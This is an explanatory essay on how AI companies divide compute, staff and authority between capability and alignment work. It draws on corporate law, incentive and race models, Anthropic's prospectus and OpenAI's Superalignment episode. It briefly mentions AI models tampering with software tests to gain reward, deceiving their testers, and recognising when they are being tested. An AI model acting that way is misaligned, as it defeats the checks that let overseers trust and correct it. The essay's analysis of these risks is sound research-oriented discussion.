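# Capability research against alignment research inside an AI company, and how governance can protect alignment priorities

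## Capability work, alignment work and who decides in a company

OpenAI, Anthropic and a few other companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They also employ researchers who try to keep those models safe. The people who build the models and the people who work on safety use the same computers and answer to the same chief executive, but their aims sometimes conflict. A safety test can delay a product launch, or be cut short to meet a launch date. How such conflicts end depends largely on corporate governance, the rules about who decides what and who can dismiss whom.

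### Two kinds of work and a blurred line

Capability research makes AI models able to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply. A typical task is to change the mix of training data so that the next model solves more programming problems. Alignment research is work on making models reliably act as their developers and users intend. An alignment researcher might check whether a model rewarded for passing software tests has learned to tamper with the tests, and then change the training to stop it. Safety work covers alignment research as well as risk testing, security, monitoring and safeguards. Someone who tries to get bioweapon instructions out of a model before its release is doing safety work but not alignment research. "Alignment staff" means employees whose main job is alignment research or other safety work.

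These definitions sort work by its aim, but one technique can serve both aims. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, developed it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to address an alignment problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour. Nobody knows how to write one for scrambling an egg, and a system trained on a rough formula can score highly without doing what was intended. The researchers linked this difficulty to worries about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems".

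Their method was a loop. A program played an Atari game or moved a simulated robot. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked which they preferred. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict those choices, and the first program trained to score well with the reward model while fresh clips went out for comparison. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total scores that the reward model gives two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

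$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

Equal scores give even odds, and a two-point lead gives about 88 percent. People had to judge less than 1 percent of what the program did. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which the researchers had no obvious formula.

The same loop trains a chatbot when written answers replace the clips, and this use gives the method commercial value, though how much is disputed. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post by one of the method's developers on the forum LessWrong, a commenter credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and estimated that this had led to something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. The author replied that training on good sample dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Another commenter thought that the free, convenient chat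 window mattered most.

The natural test was to compare two OpenAI models of the time, one trained by imitating highly rated answers and its successor trained with RLHF. Participants pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed the underlying data, so the comparison settles little and the estimates remain informed guesses. Still, the disagreement was about the size of the effect. The author accepted that ChatGPT had sped up AI, but guessed that withholding it would have delayed progress by one to four weeks.

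The overlap between alignment and capability work affects how managers divide a budget. An alignment project that also improves the product can pay for itself, but managers need another reason to give chips and staff to one that only reveals whether a model is deceiving its testers. A company that counts all its RLHF as "safety" can report a large safety effort while funding little alignment work that doesn't also improve the product.

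### What the two compete for

The most expensive resource that teams compete for is compute, the computing power that companies use to train, test and run models. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. A chip running an alignment experiment can't train the next model or serve a customer at the same time.

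Skilled staff are scarce too, and many can do either job. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, two of the six people who wrote the 2017 RLHF paper, later co-founded Anthropic. Time is even scarcer near a launch, when three more weeks of testing delay the product by three weeks. A company can give alignment a fifth of its chips, but it can't divide the final say over a model in the same way, because it must either release the model or hold it back.

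In the post introducing its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company), Anthropic argued that capability and alignment work mostly help each other, because effective safety research needs frontier models and commercial success helps pay for them. Researchers indeed cannot study the failures of a model that nobody has built. But this only supports having a capability programme of some size. It doesn't establish how large alignment's share should be or what to do when a test conflicts with a launch date. Anthropic conceded that extreme events could set the public's interests against commercial ones, and gave this as its reason for creating the Trust.

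When the aims conflict, someone may override a safety recommendation, budget or commitment in favour of another aim. During budgeting, managers may promise chips to an alignment team and then lend them to a product launch. During a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a model, staff may want to halt because of something they have seen in a half-trained version, but an executive lets the run continue. Before release, testers may ask for another month, but the company ships the model anyway.

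Not every override is a mistake, since safety staff can be wrong or overcautious. Some overrides are harder for outsiders to notice than others. A release has a public date, but giving a team only half its promised compute may leave no public trace.

### From the researcher to the shareholders

A researcher typically decides which experiment to run this week, within the team's available compute. The team lead chooses among projects and argues for more people and chips. Neither controls the size of the budget or can normally stop a launch. The chief executive and the senior managers with delegated authority hold those powers, and they also hire, promote and dismiss the staff below them. An executive can give an alignment team a decision right, meaning recognised authority over a particular decision, or a veto, meaning the right to stop a decision but not to make a different one. If an executive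 grants either of these by memo, an executive can usually withdraw it the same way.

The chief executive answers to the board of directors, which normally appoints the chief executive and can replace them. Most large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's chapter on *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do, unless the certificate of incorporation (the company's founding charter) gives some of that power to others. The board can also delegate most of its powers to a committee, such as one on safety, but only directors may sit on it, so an alignment researcher who is not a director can advise the committee but cannot vote.

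The same chapter protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees. This is sensible because directors cannot rerun a laboratory's tests themselves. It also means that a board can properly approve a release based on papers that the chief executive's staff prepared. The board then has formal authority, which is the right to decide under law, contract or company rules. But whoever wrote the papers may have much of the real authority, which is effective control over the outcome.

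Only shareholders can remove directors, who cannot dismiss one another, according to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*. Under the Delaware Code's rules on *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting, with one vote per share unless the charter provides otherwise. A majority of the voting shares can usually remove a director at any time without giving a reason. Thompson Hine's *Avoiding Tripwires* lists two exceptions: boards whose members serve staggered terms, and companies that let shareholders cast all their votes for one candidate. Shareholders do not ordinarily order a halt to a training run, but they have indirect power over a model because they can replace the directors, who can replace the chief executive.

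A person can control most of a company's votes without having put up most of the money. The *Stock and Dividends* provisions of the Delaware Code let a company create share classes, which can carry different votes and economic rights. Suppose a company sells investors 100 ordinary shares, each with one vote and a hundredth of the dividends, and issues its founder a single special share with 101 votes and no dividends. The founder would then win every general vote, even though the investors would receive all the dividends.

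A charter can also let one class of shares elect particular directors, and only that class can then remove them without cause. The Delaware Code also gives a class its own vote on charter amendments that would damage its rights. At Anthropic, one founders' share carries 50.1 percent of general votes, according to the prospectus described in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Trust elects most of the board through shares whose financial claim Morley, Berger and Simmerman call "very small" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. At OpenAI a nonprofit foundation appoints and removes the directors of the commercial company.

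### What directors of a public benefit corporation must do

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation should aim for long-term value for stockholders, and may weigh other people's interests only as a means to that end. OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are instead public benefit corporations (PBCs). Under the chapter on *Public Benefit Corporations* in the Delaware Code, a PBC's directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

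Delaware has allowed public benefit corporations since 2013, but no court there had ruled directly on their directors' duties until 29 July 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco. (Simmerman was among the outside lawyers who designed Anthropic's Trust.) The case, *Drakes Landing*, concerned MPower Financing, a student-loan company that was short of cash. A committee of independent directors accepted money from two existing lenders on terms that would raise the lenders' combined stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Other stockholders sued, relying on the *Revlon* rule, which requires directors who sell control of an ordinary company to seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders.

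The court held that this duty does not bind PBC directors, because a duty to pursue price alone contradicts their duty to balance interests. It then dismissed the claims under a safe harbour in the PBC statute. The safe harbour protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and disinterested, unless the decision was one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Greco and Guarnera (2026) note in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that the plaintiffs had conceded the committee's independence and had challenged only its search for better offers, not its balancing of the other interests. The court left open whether a stricter review might apply to some sales of control.

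Under the ruling, directors of an AI company who put safety first and delay a lucrative model after an informed, disinterested discussion have a strong defence against investors who wanted the revenue. But the statute does not say how much weight directors must give each interest they balance. A board that hears the safety case, records it in the minutes and releases the model anyway therefore has an equally strong defence, unless the choice was so bad that no sensible person would have made it. *Drakes Landing* concerned a complaint that stockholders had received too little, so it offers only indirect evidence on how a court would treat a complaint that the public had received too little.

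Few people could bring that second complaint. PBC directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries as such, so users, members of the public and employees without shares cannot sue over the balance. Plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is the smaller amount. Two percent of Anthropic would be worth $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the low end of what Mint reported for its planned listing. Listing would therefore allow far more shareholders to sue, though directors would still have the safe harbour.

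Even if a claim succeeded, the directors might pay little. If they have no conflict of interest, their failure to balance competing interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter says it does. The usual charter clauses that spare directors from paying damages can therefore apply. A company that wanted a firmer duty could write one into its charter. Anthropic judged the PBC form insufficient on its own because the form lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public.

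### Acting for someone else

A driver takes a noisy car to a garage. The mechanic, unlike the driver, can tell whether the brakes need replacing, and earns more by replacing them. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you (the agent) to serve your aims (you are the principal) when their interests differ from yours and they know more than you. The driver can pay for a second opinion. A fixed yearly fee would remove the temptation to do needless work, but the mechanic would then be tempted to skip work that the car needs.

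At each level of a company, people rely on others who know more than they do. Shareholders rely on directors, directors rely on a chief executive, and the chief executive relies on researchers who have examined the model. Paying directors in shares is a common remedy that brings their interests closer to the shareholders'. But it doesn't protect people outside the company who would be harmed if a model went wrong, because they are not principals in this chain. Even if every agent served the level above faithfully, alignment work could still get too few resources if the shareholders mainly wanted growth.

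Giving power to alignment staff makes them the board's agents, but the principal-agent problem remains. They too know things that the board cannot easily check, and they have their own careers, research programmes and shares.

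## Why commercial pressure draws effort away from alignment

Most people at an AI company divide their time among several tasks, some of which are much easier to reward than others. A manager can see a higher score on a programming test the same day. But a month spent checking whether a model deceives its testers may turn up nothing, and the manager then can't easily tell whether the model was honest or the check was weak.

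In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay people in this position. In one of their examples, a school pays teachers by test results, so the teachers may drill the tested basics and neglect curiosity and writing. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her geography students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

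### How rewards steer a researcher's time

Suppose a researcher gives effort $t_1$ to capability research and $t_2$ to safety work. The employer can't observe effort. It sees a noisy measure of each output, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and pays a wage that is linear in both:

$$w = \beta + \alpha_1 x_1 + \alpha_2 x_2$$

Here $\beta$ is a fixed salary, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the rewards per unit of measured output. In a laboratory these could include promotion or more chips for the next project as well as cash. The personal cost of effort, $C(t_1+t_2)$, depends only on the total, so an hour is equally tiring on either task, and each extra hour costs more than the last. If one unit of effort adds one unit of output and the measurement errors are independent, the job is worth this much to the researcher:

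$$\beta + \alpha_1 t_1 + \alpha_2 t_2 - C(t_1+t_2) - \tfrac{r}{2}\left(\alpha_1^2\sigma_1^2+\alpha_2^2\sigma_2^2\right)$$

The last term is how much less the pay is worth to the researcher because it is uncertain. Here $r$ is the researcher's risk aversion, and $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the variances of the noise in the two measures.

When the researcher moves an hour from one task to the other, only $\alpha_1 t_1+\alpha_2 t_2$ changes. Suppose the researcher has ten units of time and earns 3 per unit of capability progress and 1 per unit of visible safety output, such as finished test reports. Spending all ten units on capability work earns 30, and moving one of them to safety work lowers the total to 28. The researcher therefore does no safety work. The result would be the same with a safety reward of 2.9, because the researcher earns most by spending every hour on the better-rewarded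 task, however small the gap.

Real people switch less completely because they get bored with one task or care about the other. The all-or-nothing result comes from assuming that people find an hour of either task equally burdensome, so the direction of the shift is more believable than its size.

Raising the safety reward to 3 would close the gap, but the company would then be rewarding test reports. Thinking about a failure that no test covers would still earn nothing, and report-writing would now draw effort away from it, as capability work already does.

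### Weaker incentives or separate jobs

A researcher will willingly divide time between two tasks only if an extra hour earns the same on both and just repays its cost:

$$\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = C'(t_1+t_2)$$

If nobody can measure the safety work that matters, its reward is zero. The capability reward must then be zero too, which leaves a fixed salary. Employees still work, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to some limit and, within it, will work on what the employer wants.

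Suppose that limit is six units of time. On a flat salary the company gets six units instead of ten, but it can ask for three of capability and three of safety. Whether this trade is worth making depends on what the company values. If each kind of work is useless without the other, and value is the product of the two, the even split is worth nine and ten units of capability alone are worth nothing. But if a model with poor alignment still sells well, the company may prefer ten units of capability. Holmstrom and Milgrom's proof that a fixed wage is best for such jobs assumes that the job has no value when the unmeasured task gets no attention. An AI company's managers may not consider capability work worthless without alignment work, even if the public would.

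The other remedy is to separate the jobs. With two identical workers and many small tasks, the best arrangement in the model gives each task to one person. One worker takes the easily measured tasks and has strong incentives, while the other takes the hard-to-measure tasks and has weaker incentives and a somewhat lighter load. In the example, a capability researcher on a bonus supplies ten units of work and an alignment researcher on a flat salary supplies six. Two researchers on flat salaries would have supplied twelve, perhaps six of each kind. In that case, separation gives the company four more units of capability work but no more alignment work, which widens the gap between the two.

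Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide tasks among workers, since quality and output can't always be separated. Likewise, someone who chooses a chatbot's training data affects both its skill and its behaviour. Putting capability and alignment work in separate teams also passes the choice between them to the executive who allocates chips. That executive now has two tasks, one with visible results and one without, and OpenAI's failure to deliver compute that it had pledged to alignment work fits that pattern.

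When an employer cannot measure work well, it can also use rules to limit what staff may do. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain such bureaucratic limits as a sensible response to work that is hard to reward. A reserved budget or a compulsory test before release takes some choices away from people whose rewards favour capability work.

The evidence for the model comes from other industries. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies showing that electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, when individual sales were hard to measure. In fast food, franchise holders kept at least 90 percent of their sales after royalties, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive pay. Both patterns fit the theory, but neither tests how researchers behave in a laboratory.

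### A race between companies

Even a company whose pay gave its staff ideal incentives would still have rivals. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, $c-s$, wins, so every precaution slows a team down.

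The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity. At $e=0$ a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Even a company with the best motives has high enmity if it believes that its rivals would use powerful AI badly.

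The simplest case has $n$ teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. All choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning in place of a rival is worth $s \times e$, so the gain is $\varepsilon s e/\mu$. The cost is an extra chance $\varepsilon$ of disaster in the $1/n$ of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal:

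$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, enmity of 1 and $\mu=1$, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. These choices are a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing its choice alone. If one team raised its safety to 1, the main effect would be to make its less careful rival more likely to win the race.

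Armstrong and colleagues also solved their model of the race for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's capability. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas.

| Situation | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 1, $\mu=1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, $\mu=1$ | 80% | 83% | 83% |
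| Two teams, enmity 0.5, $\mu=1$ | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, $\mu=2$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Danger usually rises with the number of teams and falls as enmity between them decreases. It also falls when $\mu$ is large, because skill then decides the race and skipping precautions gains little. Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities can increase danger, because a team that learns it is weak cuts safety to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. In the two-team case at the top of the table, the teams' capabilities are on average only a third apart, and the leader can maintain only as much safety as its lead allows.

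However, adding teams can lower the danger when each team knows only its own capability and $\mu$ is high. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

The model is too simple for its percentages to forecast outcomes for OpenAI or Anthropic. It has one race with one winner, and it leaves out customers, laws and second attempts. Real companies sell competing models side by side and release new ones several times a year. The model also assumes, rather than shows, that safety is a handicap. A reader in a LessWrong discussion under the heading *ai arms race* objected that teams need some kinds of safety for their systems to work in the real world at all. Even if this objection is right, when a precaution does slow development, each company has a reason to take less of it than all of them would choose together.

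### What Anthropic told its investors

The pressures in both models appear in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so a warning there is weak evidence that the event will happen. Statements about how the business earns money and what it owes deserve more weight.

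In a draft that Reuters reviewed, Anthropic wrote that new model releases drive customers' usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of them to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic also acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on safety investment were unclear. It was describing the multitask problem, in which a company must divide its effort between a task with a measurable reward and one whose value it can't measure.

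Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports, from the amended filing of 2 November, that revenue reached $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about thirteen times the figure for the same months of 2025. Demand exceeds the compute available to serve it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that the company spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of the year and took in $16.29 billion, nearly seven dollars for each dollar spent. That ratio overstates the return on serving customers, because they were paying for models that earlier research had produced. At least 66 percent of the compute spending went on training, research and internal use, so alignment teams probably compete for chips mainly with work on the next model.

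The amended filing puts Anthropic's spending commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives $900.9 billion, about half of it due by the end of 2030, plus $150 billion to $175 billion under deals without fixed amounts. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* says Reuters found that, in an earlier draft totaling $518 billion, about 80 percent of the spending either could not be canceled or was owed whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. Under such terms, a company that holds back a model for three months must keep paying for the chips.

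Anthropic could afford such a delay in the near term. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, against $70 billion of commitments due within twelve months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. The pressure comes from the later years. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. At the latest quarter's pace, annual revenue would be about $68 billion, so it has to grow by about half just to cover those five contracts.

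Anthropic also uses its own models to build the next ones. According to Mint, Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, though this doesn't mean progress was 45 times as fast. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading of the filing that faster and faster self-improvement, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop", is the core of the business plan. On his reading, the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

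Faster research could help alignment too, but perhaps less than it helps capabilities, because a program can quickly check whether new code runs faster, while people may need weeks to judge whether a model's good behaviour is genuine. Anthropic warned that AI-assisted research could advance capabilities faster than it can develop matching safety measures, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*. It also warned that competitive pressure, among other causes, could draw it away from its mission and so damage its culture, as Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* reports.

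Enforcing its own rules also costs Anthropic revenue. The company estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. That would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the nine-month revenue figure. Some of those customers were probably rival laboratories training their models on Claude's answers, so not all of this money is relevant to public safety.

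### What investors and staff stand to gain

Investors in a fast-growing company pay for future growth. Anthropic's revenue rose by nearly half between the second and third quarters, yet Mowshowitz called this "not good growth", and the company's estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4 percent. Around the time Anthropic filed to go public in October, some current and prospective investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion, down from about $2 trillion a week earlier, amid doubts about the returns on AI spending, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's public benefit duty.

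Investors' recorded worries are about growth and spending. None of these episodes shows them punishing Anthropic for a safety delay. Outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders on most matters, so they influence the company mainly through its share price, which affects how cheaply it can raise money and how much its employees' shares are worth.

The share price directly affects employees' wealth because much of their pay can come as equity, meaning shares or options to buy shares at a fixed price. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has 1.77 billion options outstanding and up to 2.95 billion shares set aside for a new staff plan. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. If they held all the options, each one-dollar rise in the share price would be worth about $330,000 to the average employee. Former staff may hold some of the options, which would lower the average,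 and individual holdings must vary widely.

The founders have far more at stake. Each holds about 232 million to 245 million ordinary shares, according to Vedomosti's *Anthropic идет на биржу* (2026). At the $74 listing price that Mint assumes, each founder's shares would be worth $17 billion to $18 billion. The founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80 percent of their shares. The pledges change who benefits from a high share price, but a founder who wants to fund good causes still has a reason to want the price to be high.

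Equity probably has little effect on everyday research choices, because one researcher among 5,300 can hardly move the share price by choosing one experiment over another. It matters more for decisions big enough to affect the share price. If cancelling a launch cut a $74 share price by 5 percent, an employee with the average holding given above would lose about $1.2 million. Alignment researchers on flat salaries would lose money too, so shared equity partly undoes the benefit of giving them separate jobs.

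Equity also gives staff a reason to prevent failures that would ruin the company. Someone whose options could be worth a lot in five years has good reason to avoid a scandal next year. But shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so if a model did more damage than the whole company is worth, other people would bear the rest.

### The case that safety and profit support each other

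A business that lets a model edit its software or handle its accounts needs the model to do what its staff asked. A model that deletes files or invents figures costs the customer money and may lose the supplier the contract. As customers hand over longer and more valuable tasks, they should pay more for reliability, and the market would then fund alignment research. Anthropic put models that act in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" first among its 88 risk factors. Customers have also stayed with Anthropic, which presents itself as cautious. As a group, those who were buying a year earlier now spend about nine times as much, even counting the ones who left, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

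On this view, both models are wrong about the business. No team gains by cutting a part of safety if that part raises the team's score in the race, and safety work is rewarded if customers measure reliability for themselves.

The spending figures can't show whether customers came for reliability or capability, since the same model supplies both. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites surveys in which business buyers report persistent trouble with reliability and security. The surveys show unmet demand, but also that businesses are adopting the models anyway, and at a growing rate. Mowshowitz attributes part of Anthropic's weaker third quarter to how its models compared with rivals' in practical quality, which suggests that customers will switch for a better product.

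Customers reward only the safety they can notice. A model that serves them well while hiding its intentions from testers would sell just as well as an honest one, at least until something went wrong. People harmed by a criminal using a model may never have been customers. Commercial incentives therefore give a company good reason to work on everyday reliability but only a weak reason to work on rare or hidden failures, which alignment staff are often there to find.

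The opposing case is stronger when it rests on Anthropic's argument that safety research needs frontier models. In its draft prospectus, the company called a model's potential to recognise that it is being tested a "significant limitation" on judging its safety. Researchers can't study that problem on a model too weak to recognise a test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that he and his co-founders left OpenAI believing that more compute would keep improving models but would never by itself give them good values. Contrary Research quotes him as saying that scaling up needed something else, "which is alignment or safety". If he is right, a company that neglects alignment ends up with a worse product.

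Holmstrom and Milgrom's algebra has room for work that helps other work. When the second task cannot be measured and the two tasks are not perfect substitutes, the best reward for the first is

$$\alpha_1=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma_1^2\left(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are how much the company gains from a little more of each task. $C_{12}$ is how much harder an hour of capability work makes the same person's next hour of safety work, and $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are how quickly each task grows more tiring. If $C_{12}$ is positive, the tasks compete for the researcher's attention and the company should reward capability less. If it is negative, because training a model makes it easier for the same person to study its faults, the company should reward capability more.

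The formula has no term for the extra value of having both outputs together, so a company can profit greatly from having both capability and alignment while each researcher still has a reason to work on the one that pays. The argument that alignment needs frontier models gives a company a reason to want both kinds of work, but not its staff a reason to do both.

Finally, a careful company in the lead may be able to set standards for the rest. The race model partly supports this. When every team knows where the others stand, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 1, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the safety level from 0.2 to 0.8. If the most likely alternative leader is reckless, it is better for a careful company to be in front. But the company has to do capability research quickly to gain and keep the lead, and its rivals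 may speed up in response.

The Indian Express reports from the October filing that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, even as it raced to meet demand. This is some evidence that a leading company will sometimes give up speed, but one delay doesn't show that other companies would do the same. Security problems, such as the theft of a model, also threaten a company's business more directly than most alignment problems do.

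Amodei has called for AI companies to slow the development of increasingly powerful models. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. A team in the race model would behave the same way if it wanted more safety than the equilibrium allows. To escape that equilibrium, Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements between teams, mergers and other steps that build trust.

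## How computing power and staff are divided

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to alignment research. This is the best-known promise of its kind, and people familiar with the work say that OpenAI didn't keep it. Their accounts describe in unusual detail how an AI company allocates its chips.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI made the promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new team led by co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. The team would work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Methods such as RLHF rely on people to judge a model's answers, and OpenAI expected that people could not reliably judge a superintelligent system. It wanted to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, then run it on vast amounts of compute. It hoped to solve the core technical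 problems within four years.

The team planned to train models that help people judge the work of other models, and to automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside a model's network. It also planned to deliberately train some misaligned models and check whether its methods caught them. This work required training and running large models repeatedly, so the team needed computing power as much as staff.

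OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligent AI. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports that most of the existing alignment team joined the new team, and that Leike wrote on Twitter that 20 percent of compute was "not a small amount".

Ten months later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024, in Fortune) reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that its chips came out of the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra chips, or "flex" compute, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered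 the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, helped make the decisions.

In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model successfully controlled a stronger one. But one source told Kahn that the shortage of compute had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, with Sutskever voting in favour, and Altman returned after the staff rebelled. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five sources said that compute became harder to get after this, and the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said that the team had been short of chips from the start. If the five are right, the team's compute budget depended heavily on Sutskever's standing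 with his colleagues, but if the shortage was there from the start, even his support as chief scientist had not secured enough chips.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and any who had worked on the team had a reason to say it was short of resources. But Leike said much the same under his own name when he resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute", and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, until "we reached a breaking point", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) report in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

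OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs there. It did not respond to Kahn's questions about the compute. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike publicly and wrote that the company had to keep strengthening its safety work as each new model raised the stakes. They emphasized testing models under development much more than theories about how to make later, more powerful ones safe. There is a reasonable case for that emphasis, because researchers can learn things from an existing model that they can't learn from an imagined one. But OpenAI had promised the compute for preparing for models that did not exist yet.

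Altman later told The New Yorker that so many safety researchers had left because his "vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he leads alignment staff.

### The teams that followed

By August 2024, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked at OpenAI on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most work as well as people) were still there, according to an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned (Fortune, 2024). The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that the company's AGI Readiness team ended in October when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned.

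At about the same time, OpenAI set up a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam, which The Next Web describes as Superalignment's successor. OpenAI said the team's purpose was to keep its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". The team lasted 16 months. In February 2026 OpenAI confirmed to TechCrunch that it had reassigned the members (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). Achiam became "chief futurist" and resigned that July, according to Gizmodo.

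Days after Achiam resigned, news came that Johannes Heidecke, who had run OpenAI's safety systems since 2024, was leaving too. OpenAI had merged its safety and research organisations under Mia Glaese, now vice president of research and safety. Safety teams report to Glaese, who reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, published by aidatumpoint, reports that Chen told staff in a memo that demands on safety kept increasing because the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and had shortened its release cycles. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

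Chen's argument has some force, because an alignment researcher who works alongside the training team can correct a faulty reward before the model learns from it. A separate team that first sees the model two weeks before launch can do little except object. In a post about a grant to outside researchers, OpenAI also argued that responsible development requires safety work to be tightly integrated with development. But critics of the merger told The Next Web that safety staff who report to a research executive have less independence and less power to delay a product.

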